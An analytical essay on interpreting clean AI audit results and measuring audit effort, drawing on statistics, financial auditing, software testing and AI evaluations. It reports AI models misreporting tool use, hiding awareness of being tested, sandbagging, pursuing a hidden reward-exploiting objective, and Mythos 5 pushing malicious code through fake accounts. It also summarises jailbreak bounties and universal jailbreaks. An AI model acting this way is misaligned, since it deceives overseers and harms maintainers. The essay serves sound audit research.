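Many audits consist of a long series of tests in which nothing goes wrong. Surgeons are in the same position when an operation has not yet caused a particular complication. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) restates a rule that the statistician Hanley explained in 1983. If none of *n* patients had the complication, and *n* is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without the complication can therefore rule out a rate much above 3%, but not a rate of 2%.

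The 3 comes from a short calculation. If each trial fails independently with probability *q*, the probability that all *n* succeed is (1 − *q*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *q* gives roughly 3/*n*. If the failure rate were any higher, *n* trials without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time.

A hundred thousand queries without a failure give an upper bound of 3 in 100,000 on the failure rate. A chatbot that handles 100 million conversations a day could fail 3,000 times a day without exceeding that bound. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a test of 1 million. The chance of seeing it is just under 10%, and an auditor would need about 30 million conversations to raise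 that to 95%.

Readers can also easily mistake the bound for an estimate. If an auditor runs 100 tests in one area and 1,000 in another, all clean, the bounds are 3% and 0.3%. A reader who took these as estimates would conclude that the first area was ten times as dangerous, although the only known difference is the number of tests. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such bounds out of caution can backfire when they feed into later decisions. Supposedly neutral starting assumptions don't solve the problem, because two common choices give different average failure rates after 100 clean tests, about 1% and 0.5%. The paper recommends putting whatever is already known into the starting probability, so readers would again have to argue about *p*.

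### The Good–Turing estimate

The rule of three treats all failures as one kind of event, but an auditor may also want to know whether further searching would turn up new kinds. Ecologists face the same question when they count insect species in a rainforest. If many species have appeared in their traps only once, they have probably missed many more. If every species has appeared dozens of times, they have probably seen most of what their traps can catch.

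The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next specimen belongs to a species not yet seen is roughly the number of species seen exactly once divided by the number of specimens collected so far.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies the estimate to *fuzzing*, in which a tool called a fuzzer runs a program on many randomly altered inputs to see whether it crashes. Each input counts as a specimen, and each distinct path through the program's code counts as a species. Böhme ran a popular fuzzer, AFL, on a widely used image library. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs without a crash, and 447 paths had come up exactly once. Dividing 447 by 63.6 million gives an estimated chance of about 7 in a million that the next input would take a new path. After another 12 hours, AFL had tried 124.8 million inputs in total, only 95 paths had come up exactly once, and the estimate had fallen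 to about 8 in 10 million.

An undiscovered crash would have to lie on an undiscovered path, so the same figure is an upper bound on the chance that the next input causes a new crash. The bound works because Böhme also counted harmless paths. An auditor who counted only failures and found none would estimate the chance as zero, which is too low. To use the method after finding no failures, an AI auditor would also have to sort the model's acceptable behaviour into kinds and record how often each occurred.

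Böhme also tried a cruder indicator, the time since the last discovery, and found that it could swing by up to four orders of magnitude within a minute. An auditor who writes that the last few days produced nothing new is relying on much the same indicator. Predicting future progress was also risky. Ten minutes into the test, AFL had run 70.5% of the library's code statements. The forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%, but the actual figure was 83.3% because AFL adapts its search to what it has already found. Human auditors constantly do the same, so one good idea can reveal a new class of failures after days of finding nothing.

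Böhme notes that these figures hold only for inputs that AFL could generate from its starting files, so they don't cover bugs that only other inputs would trigger.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea to AI agents. Its method gives an upper bound on the chance that the next session will show a new kind of failure. An ordinary 95% bound assumes that the tester fixed the sample size in advance, but this one holds whenever the tester stops, even if they give in to the temptation to keep checking the figure and stop when it looks good.

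Li and colleagues tried the method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures fell into 538 kinds. Even certifying that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average. Letting a cheaper automated judge do most of the labelling cut the number of careful checks to 896, but raised the number of sessions to 8,943. The method also ignores how bad a failure is, so a leaked password and a catastrophe each count as one new kind. Li and colleagues accept that no method based on sampling can put an upper limit on the expected harm from failures that are extremely rare and arbitrarily severe.

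### Audit tests are not random draws

The rule of three requires independent trials with a constant chance of failure, as O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* points out. For either method's results to apply to a product in use, the tests must also resemble that use. AI audits often meet none of these conditions.

If an engineer produced the hundred thousand clean queries by varying the wording of 50 templates, and each template either works on the model or doesn't, the auditor has in effect run 50 trials. The upper bound is then about 6% of such templates, not 0.003%. The chance of failure also changes when the developer changes the product.

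Auditors also choose their tests deliberately, and good ones look where failures seem likely. This is sensible, but it means the result can't easily be converted into a rate for ordinary use. Li and colleagues can correct for uneven sampling if the tester knows how much it differs from real use. For example, a tester who makes coding tasks ten times as common as they are among customers can give each one a tenth of the weight. But nobody knows how often real users would send an attack that an expert made up on the spot.

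The average rate is the wrong measure for misuse because attackers don't choose their requests at random. They try things until something works, then use it again. OpenAI reports that AISI's experts found a single way past GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. Checking a million requests from ordinary users and finding no problems would not have revealed this method.

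For unintended behaviour in everyday use, testers can get closer to random draws. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had the new model write its own. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour in three releases, the predicted rates correlated strongly with the rates after release. Outsiders can't normally access such conversations, but the team also tried WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Predictions from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those from OpenAI's own recent data.

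Even so, one failure shows how a clean result from realistic conversations could mislead. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real product. An auditor who sampled 50,000 simulated conversations would have had about a 43% chance of seeing no cases. If none appeared, the rule of three would have given an upper bound of 6 per 100,000, about a sixth of the real rate.

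### Models that suspect a test

Unlike a company's invoices, which stay the same when an auditor examines them, an AI model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. In 2026, models had plenty of opportunity to detect this. Williams and colleagues gave the model GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. For every type of traditional test, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts as tests, compared with only 5.38% of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions.

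Besides recognising a test when asked, a model can think about whether it is being tested while it works. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that, in AISI's testing, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as intended, in 96% of cases.

A model can suspect that it is being tested without changing its behaviour. The evaluator Apollo checked whether GPT-5.5 would *sandbag*, meaning deliberately do badly, when it had reason to think that high scores might block its release. The model still answered almost everything correctly. But Apollo also read its reasoning and found clear signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of the samples, compared with none in a comparison condition. OpenAI published both findings and advised against reading too much into the first.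 A reader who saw only the scores would have had no reason to lower the detection probability.

An auditor may also find nothing when checking a model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites AISI's tests of Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6. That model correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed awareness of being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 72% and 11% for its predecessor. Finding no mention of testing in such a model's reasoning is therefore weak evidence that it suspected nothing.

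How much this weakens a clean result depends on whether the AI model recognises some of the tests or all of them. Suppose, in the illustrative model, that a flawed AI model hides its flaw whenever it recognises a test, and that it recognises half of them at random. The auditor's rate of discovery then drops by half. With full access, 100 clean hours leave an 8.4% chance of a flaw instead of 3.3%, and another 100 hours make up the difference. But if something about the format lets the AI model recognise every test, the flaw belongs to the share that the auditor can't see, and extra hours of the same tests can't reveal it. The near-perfect recognition of traditional tests makes this second case more worrying.

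Bad behaviour is much more reliable evidence than good behaviour. In July 2026, during an AISI hacking test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer into accepting it. The model often reasoned that the people it targeted were part of a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this reasoning in replicas of the original set-up and found that the model's reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in cases where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model believes that nothing is real.

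There is no equivalent recommendation for restoring confidence in a clean result, but an auditor can at least report the result together with what they learned about the models' awareness of tests. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) did this in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, where they looked for models sabotaging research and reported no confirmed case in four models.

Experts with far better access than readers can still disagree about what a model's good behaviour is evidence of. Anthropic and AISI both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they tested after the July incident, and that newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because they were trained better or because they were aware of being tested.

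## Does more recorded effort mean a better audit?

When experts disagree about what a clean result shows, a reader may instead judge an audit by how hard the auditors looked. In the illustrative formula for detection probability, every extra hour raises the chance of detection. If this were true of real audits, a reader could rank two audits with equal access by their hours. Researchers in accounting and software testing have tested versions of this idea on thousands of cases. There is less evidence on AI, but Anthropic has published the hours for two similar tests that had different results.

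### Audit hours in Greece

Few countries make auditors' hours public, so most studies of financial auditing infer effort from the fee. *Audit effort and earnings management* (Caramanis and Lennox, 2008) uses the actual hours for 9,738 audits in Greece between 1994 and 2002.

They compared the hours with signs that managers had made profits look better than they were. Such signs often appear in *accruals*, entries that record income or costs at a different time from the cash. For example, a company that delivers goods in December and is paid in February records the sale in December. These entries require judgement, which managers can use to overstate profit. Researchers estimate what accruals would be normal for a company in its circumstances, and call the rest *abnormal*. A positive abnormal accrual raises the reported profit.

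Where auditors had worked fewer hours, abnormal accruals were more often positive than negative, and the positive ones were larger. Companies were also more likely to push their earnings up to zero or just above it, which avoids reporting a loss. All three patterns remained after Caramanis and Lennox allowed for the possibility that the state of the accounts also influences the hours. In an Italian study, *Does Mandatory IFRS Adoption Affect Audit Hours and the Effectiveness to Constrain*, more audit hours also went together with lower abnormal accruals.

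An abnormal accrual is a statistical estimate, not a proven error, and nobody assigned the hours at random. Still, this direct measure of effort gives good evidence that effort matters.

Fees are a weaker measure of audit effort than hours. *Mandatory Corporate Governance Rules and Auditor Behavior* found that after Greece introduced new governance rules, audit fees rose but hours did not rise to match. The extra money may have paid auditors for taking on risk. A higher price for an AI audit could likewise reflect the auditor's risk rather than more work.

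Raw hours also have to be compared with a baseline, because a bank takes longer to audit than a shop. *Determinants of audit time as a proxy of audit quality* divides the actual hours by the minimum that the Greek auditors' institute prescribed for the job. Dividing SecureBio's four days with Astra by AEF-1's benchmark of at least 20 days gives a ratio of at most 0.2.

### Risky clients get more hours

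An auditor who expects trouble plans more work. Imagine 100 sound companies, whose auditors work 500 hours each, and 100 shaky ones, whose auditors work 1,000. After the audits, two of the sound companies and ten of the shaky ones still have a serious error in their accounts. If the auditors of the shaky companies had also stopped at 500 hours, they might have missed 20 errors, twice as many. But a comparison of only hours and errors would make the extra work look harmful, because the longer audits left five times as many errors as the shorter ones.

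Real studies have run into this problem. They often measure errors by counting *restatements*, which are corrections to accounts that a company has already published. In theory, more effort should mean fewer restatements, but several studies found no relationship, or found more restatements where there was more effort. Lobo and Zhao (2013), in *Relation between Audit Effort and Financial Report Misstatements*, give two reasons for the conflict. The first is that auditors do more work when they see more risk, which biases the comparison against long audits. The second is that researchers had mixed annual reports with quarterly ones, which aren't audited, so audit effort can't be expected to prevent errors in them.

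When they took the risk of misstatement into account, Lobo and Zhao found that companies that paid unusually high audit fees had fewer restatements. But accountants haven't settled the matter. *Do Clients Get What They Pay For* (2018) contrasts this result with one by Hribar and colleagues, who found that unusually high fees went with more restatements and suggested that riskier clients were charged more.

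*On Controlling for Misstatement Risk* warns that accounting for this risk by comparing only companies with the same record of past restatements can introduce another bias, because the record contains only the misstatements that somebody detected. Detection also raises the audit fee, since the auditor does more work and takes a more negative view of the client. Two companies with equally bad accounts may therefore have different records and pay different fees because only one was caught.

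Readers of AI audits face the same difficulty with much less data. A developer may commission a longer audit because a model is more dangerous, or an auditor may ask for a second week because something looked odd in the first. In either case, the longer audit would suggest a riskier model, not a safer one. Hours are easier to interpret when the same auditor examines successive versions of one product, though the risk can also change between versions.

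### Disclosure in South Korea and the United States

South Korea requires companies to disclose audit hours, so investors can compare them from year to year. The country later strengthened its law on external audits, and data for 2016 to 2022 show that hours, total fees and fees per hour all rose as a result. Restatements also rose, as one would expect if auditors were finding more of the existing errors.

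Investors seem to have understood this. Before the change, they treated a restatement as bad news about the company. Afterwards they reacted less negatively, especially when the auditors had put in more effort. A record of effort can therefore help readers interpret a bad finding as well as a clean one. An AI developer whose auditors found five problems in months of work isn't necessarily worse than one whose auditors found none in two days.

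The United States came close to requiring more disclosure. On 21 November 2024, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies, approved new rules. They would have made audit firms report standard figures about the firm and about individual audits, including partners' workload and the share of work done by senior staff. The rules also needed approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Withdrawal of Proposed Rules* (2025), the board filed them the next day. It withdrew them on 11 February 2025, after the change of administration.

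The case for the rules was that investors can't see how an audit firm staffs its work and have to trust its signature. When the board withdrew the rules, it said it still hoped to "protect investors and increase transparency", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *US Audit Board Yanks Firm Transparency Rules to Gain SEC Support* (2025). Both projects stayed on the board's agenda, but Ho doubted whether revised versions would appear in the following four years (*In a Win for Audit Firms, PCAOB Withdraws Transparency Rules*, 2025).

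The AICPA, the main American accountants' body, had warned that the rules could drive small and medium-sized firms out of auditing listed companies, according to WICPA's *PCAOB withdraws proposed rules on firm and engagement metrics* (2025). Bramwell's *PCAOB Pulls Rules on Audit Firm Metrics* (2025) also lists many of the largest firms among the opponents.

The research on risky clients also supports the critics, because an investor who ranked audits by hours might well rank them wrongly. But outsiders cannot correct for risk without published hours, and the Greek results exist only because researchers could get the figures. The worry about small firms is partly valid in AI, where many evaluators are small non-profits that might find a full set of metrics a real burden. They could still state in one sentence how many people worked for how many days.

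### Code coverage and the number of tests

Software engineers have a measure similar to audit coverage called *code coverage*, the share of a program's code that a set of tests runs. A test can't find a fault in code it never runs, so many textbooks recommend high coverage as a sign of good testing.

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, checked this on five large Java programs. They assembled 31,000 sets of between three and 3,000 tests, chosen at random from those the developers had written. They used a tool to introduce thousands of small faults into each program, such as a reversed condition, and counted how many each set detected.

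Inozemtseva and Holmes found that the correlation between coverage and the share of all faults detected always fell when they compared only sets with the same number of tests. Across sets of different sizes, the correlation was between 0.79 and 0.95 in every program, but the sets with higher coverage usually contained more tests. (A correlation of 1 means that ranking the sets by coverage also ranks them perfectly by faults detected, and 0 means that the two rankings are unrelated.) For Apache POI, a library for handling Microsoft documents, the correlation fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on the size of the sets. For Joda Time, which handles dates, it fell from at least 0.80 to almost zero.

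More demanding kinds of coverage made little difference. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that low coverage helps find neglected parts of a program, but that high coverage doesn't show that the tests are good, because a test can run a faulty line without revealing the fault. Similarly, the invented two-day team's few questions touched on biological misuse but might not have revealed a problem there.

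Holmes later criticised this method in a paper with Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set* (2020). They argue that coverage and size are so closely tied that holding one constant is bound to weaken the apparent effect of the other. They also point out that real developers don't pick tests at random until they reach a target number.

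They ran a different experiment with 231 real faults. For each fault, they built a set of tests one at a time, adding a test only if it covered something new, and repeated this 100 times. On average, the resulting sets were more likely to detect the fault than random sets of the same size. So coverage helped choose the next test, even though it may be a poor measure of a finished set's quality. An AI auditor could use a list of safety areas in the same way, to decide what to examine next.

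Chen and colleagues also object to counting tests at all. A developer can merge a set of tests into one, or split it into any number of smaller ones, without changing what the set checks or what it costs to run. They recommend measuring running time or budget directly.

### Anthropic's private bounty and public demonstration

In AI, Anthropic's tests of its *constitutional classifiers* come closest to comparing effort with results. These filters check what users send to a model and what it writes back. Anthropic wanted to know whether anyone could find a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that defeats the safeguards on nearly all dangerous requests in some field.

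*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a private bug bounty that offered invited participants up to $15,000 for breaking a prototype. Anthropic then opened a demonstration to the public in February 2025 and added the results to its post, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

| | Private bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active, of 405 invited | 339 |
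| Duration | Two months | Seven days |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | About 3,700 |
| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Questions to answer | 10 | 8 |
| People who got detailed answers to all of them | 0 | 4 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |

The two tests differed in both system and conditions, so the longer one did not necessarily miss what the shorter one found. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a real product, and some attacks may have failed only because it refused so much. In the bounty, participants could usually try again once after hearing which answers had passed, while in the demonstration an automated grader gave participants much quicker feedback.

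Even if the systems had been identical, the results would be less contradictory than they look. If each hour counts as a trial, the rule of three gives an upper bound for the bounty of about one universal jailbreak per 1,600 hours. At that rate, 3,700 hours would produce about two on average, so finding one in a second test of similar length is consistent with the first result.

In the demonstration, nobody answered all eight questions during the first five days, and then four participants did so on the sixth and seventh. An auditor who had stopped after the fifth day would have reported a clean result. If the work had been spread evenly over the week and successes came independently at a constant rate, the chance of all four falling in the last two days would have been less than 1%. The participants were probably learning as they went, and Anthropic had announced cash prizes on the third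 day, which may have drawn more effort. An hour of testing can be much more productive late in a test than at the start, at least when success requires several steps.

The number of hours spent on the bounty is an estimate. Sharma and colleagues divided the usage logs into periods of fixed length and counted the periods in which each participant was active. They calibrated the result against participants' self-reported hours, and warn that this may have made the total too high. Their 90% interval is 3,242 to 7,417 hours, and their headline figure of "over 3,000" is sensibly close to the lower end.

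The team also had to decide what counted as a failure. One report in the bounty seemed at first to contain a universal jailbreak, but they traced it to a mistake in how Anthropic had deployed the system and did not count it as a failure of the classifiers. That is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but the deployment mistake would have been a finding in an audit of the whole product.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) tested a later version for over 1,700 hours, and no attack drew fully detailed answers to all eight questions. The later system may well be stronger, but the hours alone can't establish that, because 1,700 hours without a successful attack rules out less than 4,720 hours without one.

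### Time to the first failure

If auditors report only the total hours they spent testing, such as 3,000, readers still have to guess how hard the system was to break. The time testers took to find the first failure, such as seven hours, measures that difficulty, though it also depends on who the testers were.

AISI reports effort in this second way. It has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so it can now distinguish systems by how long they take to break, but not by whether they can be broken. The latest trend it has published, in the December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, comes from comparing two models released six months apart, both tested with requests about biological misuse. Experts broke the first in ten minutes using a weakness that was already public. Breaking the second took them more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new method.

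Each of these times comes from a single search, so luck could explain some of the gap. Under the simple assumption that both systems were equally hard and discovery came at a constant rate, the second search would take at least 40 times as long as the first only about once in 41 attempts. So the gap probably isn't just luck, particularly as the second model required a new method. The gap is weaker evidence of an industry-wide trend, because AISI found that safeguards varied widely between companies.

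The time needed to break a model's safeguards varies by subject. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the non-profit FAR.AI, the speaker describes a model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harmful request. A developer that published only the first figure would be accurate about its best-defended area but would leave out the weaker ones.

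More recently, AISI took six hours to develop a method for getting past GPT-5.5's safeguards, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Comparing this figure with the earlier pair doesn't show that progress has stalled, because the requests concerned hacking rather than biology. OpenAI updated the safeguards afterwards, and a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking how well the final version worked.

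Measuring effort in money instead of time can make partly automated searches easier to compare. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap in Frontier AI Model* (2026), the first universal jailbreak cost about $58 to find on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so FAR.AI reported a cost above $14,200 for both. This is a good way to publish a clean result because it shows how extensive the search was. The bound applies only to FAR.AI's method, which combined publicly documented techniques, and a new technique might cost far less.

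In the same test, FAR.AI ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones on each model. On Grok 4.5, it counted 63 universal jailbreaks from the random attacks and 385 from the expert-guided ones, which is about 12 times as many per attack. A report that gave only the total of 1,500 attacks would not show how much skill mattered.

Time to first failure works best where an auditor is trying to break something, as with misuse safeguards or security. It is harder to apply to governance, where an auditor reading board minutes may find no single moment when the company's decision-making fails.

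### How to inflate an effort figure

The easiest way to make an audit look bigger is to choose a generous definition of effort. Sharma and colleagues counted people as active only if they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. A less careful company could have reported all 405 people it invited, or the 800 who applied. It could also have counted the hours that auditors spent on training, waiting for access or writing the report, even though none of this, necessary or not, tests anything.

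A total can also hide how the auditors divided their time. If the hypothetical five-week team spent 140 of its 150 person-days on cyber misuse and five on each of the other two areas, its report could truthfully state that 150 person-days went into three areas. Most readers would assume closer to 50 each. The 140 days might also reveal little more than 40 would, because extra hours of the same tests eventually add almost nothing. Query counts are even easier to inflate, because an auditor can keep rewording the same few templates.

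Measuring time to first failure removes the reward for padding, because an auditor who wastes a day makes the system look harder to break than it was, and a competing team may soon show that it was easier. But the measure also tempts a developer to hire weaker testers, pick its best-defended subject, or define failure more strictly. In Anthropic's demonstration, four people got detailed answers to every question, but only one used a method that met the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic published both numbers, but a company that published only the second would have reported a quarter as many failures.

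### Hours worked by AI agents

All of these figures are harder to interpret when AI agents do much of the auditing, as they did for METR's analysis of the Hugging Face incident. An auditor can accumulate 10,000 agent-hours in a day by running 1,000 agents for ten hours.

The amount of work done in an agent-hour also varies. AISI built a simulated company network as its hardest hacking test and gave it to several OpenAI models. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, while a median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. An auditor using the older model on a similar network could find no weaknesses and still report far more agent-hours than one using the newer model.

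Counting tokens instead of hours doesn't solve the problem. In one of its hacking evaluations, AISI improved the *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. The better scaffold reached the same success rate with about 13% of the tokens. An auditor using the worse scaffold would therefore report nearly eight times as many tokens for the same result. AISI has also released optstop, a tool that ends a test early once the estimates are precise or stable enough. Auditors who use it will report less computing effort for results that are about as reliable.

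Human hours remain scarce, so they may become more informative than agent-hours. Somebody has to decide what the agents should look for and check whether their findings are real. Ten thousand agent-hours are little evidence of a good audit if one person skimmed the output in an afternoon. But a low number of human hours is hard to interpret too, since good agents may have left less to check.

Software testers can measure detection without counting hours. Inozemtseva and Holmes suggest judging tests by the share of artificial faults they catch. An AI auditor could likewise ask a colleague to hide known flaws in a test system, then report how many the agents found. That would give a rough estimate of the probability of detecting similar flaws, whether the search took 15 agent-hours or 10,000.

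## Can more effort make up for restricted access?

Researchers can also use planted flaws to measure the effect of access, by giving auditors different material when they search the same system. The illustrative formula for detection probability was based on the assumption that restricted access limits how much an auditor can find, however long they work. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that this is true for some audit questions, but that for others an auditor with little access can get nearly the same answer by querying the system more.

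### Measuring access, data and computing power together

Goyal and colleagues varied three of an auditor's resources at once: how far into a model it can see, how many queries it can make, and how much computing capacity it has to analyse the answers.

In their method, a researcher picks something to measure, such as whether a model's reply is a lie, and a score for how well the auditor measures it. The researcher then builds a *probe*, a small neural network that stands in for the auditor by taking in whatever the auditor could see and outputting a verdict. The researcher trains and tests the probe under every combination of the three resources, such as 100 queries with no view of the model's internals, or 100 queries with a view of one internal layer. A badly designed probe would make the resources look less useful than they are, so the researcher tries several designs and keeps the best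 score for each combination.

An auditor's score can be plotted against any two resources, such as access and number of queries. A *level curve* joins all the combinations that give the same score, like a contour line on a map. If one curve passes through both "little access, many queries" and "more access, few queries", an auditor can use more queries to make up for restricted access without losing quality. If the curves run parallel to the query axis, extra queries don't improve the score, and the auditor needs something else.

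Only a researcher who has every level of access and already knows the right answers can draw such a map. An auditor in a real audit has neither, so the method is meant to produce general lessons for people who set audit rules. Goyal and colleagues tried it on three tasks.

| | Fairness gap | Swapped answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question for the auditor | How differently does the model treat two groups? | Did the developer pass on the model's real answer? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
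| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 for each model |
| Size of the probe | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |
| What helped most | Queries and computing capacity | Access | Access to one internal layer |

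### Where the trade works and where it fails

The classifiers in the fairness task sort cases into two classes, as a hiring tool might. The fairness gap is the difference between two groups' average results. Larger probes reduced the average error in the estimated gap by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. With moderately large probes, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10. Deeper access to the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a property of the model's outputs, so an auditor who collects enough outputs has nearly everything needed to estimate it. The impact ratios that New York requires for hiring tools are also calculated from outputs, so deeper access would probably add little to those figures.

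Access mattered far more when the developer might be cheating. In the second task, the auditor sends a query and a dishonest developer returns the model's answer to a different query. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by how often it would rank a randomly chosen false answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the probe was given only the model's yes-or-no answer, it scored about 0.5 regardless of its size or the number of queries. Adding the model's raw numerical score raised the result by 0.08 on average, the last internal layer by another 0.06, and the first internal layer by 0.05. More queries helped only when the probe was given more than the yes-or-no answer, and they helped little beyond about 100 per model.

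The access an auditor needs also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. Goyal and colleagues had their imaginary developer choose substitute answers that the model gave with about the same confidence as the real ones. When the developer ignored confidence, an auditor could catch nearly all the swaps from the raw score alone.

For the lie-detection task, they used a public collection of about 5,000 labelled replies from each of four language models. Access to the layer closest to the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. The table compares extra data with extra access for the largest probe. "Without layers" means that the probe received the reply and a summary of the probabilities the model assigned to its words, but no data from the model's layers.

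| Model | 3,000 replies, without layers | 100 replies, with one layer | 3,000 replies, with one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |

On average, thirty times as much data did not quite make up for the missing layer, but the result varied a lot between models. For Qwen, one layer helped far more than the 2,900 extra replies, while for Gemma the two helped about equally and for Mistral the extra replies helped more. A regulator who based an access rule on Qwen would ask for too much on Mistral, and a rule based on Mistral would ask for too little on Qwen.

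All these scores are for the kind of lie the probes were trained on, where hidden instructions told the model to deceive the user. When Goyal and colleagues tested the probes on other kinds of lie, the average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing on one kind, where a model gives a wrong answer to someone who says they want to build a weapon. Extra data made probes with access to internal layers slightly worse at detecting new kinds of lie, possibly because they learned the peculiarities of the lies in their training data. Auditors rarely know in advance what kind of lie to look for, so 0.67 is probably the better guide to what they could achieve.

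Goyal and colleagues describe their scores as lower bounds, since a cleverer method might get more out of the same resources. Two of the three tasks used tiny simulated classifiers with five inputs each, and the third used benchmark data and covered only one audit question. The study also leaves out much of what audit effort normally includes. "Compute" means the size of the probe, and nobody chose each query based on the previous answer, as a good human tester would. Goyal and colleagues also left out the length of the audit, which they suggest others could add, so their results are better evidence about queries than about person-days.

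### Auditing games

In an *auditing game*, one team builds a model with a secret flaw, and teams of human auditors try to find it. In a game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, the builders trained a model to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, and to keep this objective secret. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), several teams uncovered the objective, but their success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without the data failed.

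This result is often taken as evidence for deeper access, and it does provide some. But the losing team could use the model only through an API, as Goyal and colleagues note, so it lacked both the weights and the data. We can't tell from the game which of the two the team needed. It may also have lost because it was weaker or unlucky.

People can't play the same game twice, because they remember the answer, but AI agents can. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an agent that replayed this game many times from the same starting point. Working alone, it found the hidden objective 13% of the time, and it often failed because it fixated on an early idea. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. The extra effort helped, but these agents already had good access, and Anthropic found that their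 tools for reading the model's internals and searching its training data were both key to winning. Anthropic had also used the game to develop the agents, so the success rates may be inflated.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe a later game in which a team of auditors examined five models, two of which were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on some tests. The auditors had 160 person-hours to question the models, read their answers and inspect their internals, but they were not allowed to train them. They caught one of the sandbagging models, missed the other and wrongly accused all three of the sound models.

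The auditors then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. This time they caught the sandbagger they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five models correctly, which is worse than chance. Training on a single correct answer to a test question brought out the full ability of every sandbagging model, which better prompts had not done reliably. The same training sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been. This matters less to an auditor who wants to know how dangerous a model could be, because the higher score is the one to report in either case.

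The extra hours and the extra access came together, so the game doesn't fully separate their effects. Still, another 80 hours of the original methods probably wouldn't have helped as much, since those methods had produced so many false accusations. Taylor and colleagues warn that one team and ten models (counting a practice round) are too few to estimate a detection rate. Their models were also built to fool auditors, so they may have been harder to catch than a model that learned to sandbag by accident.

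An audit needs much less when a model doesn't try to hide. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested a lighter version of Anthropic's own audit on five models, three of which Anthropic had trained to sabotage its work. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who had two hours to study the results identified all five models correctly.

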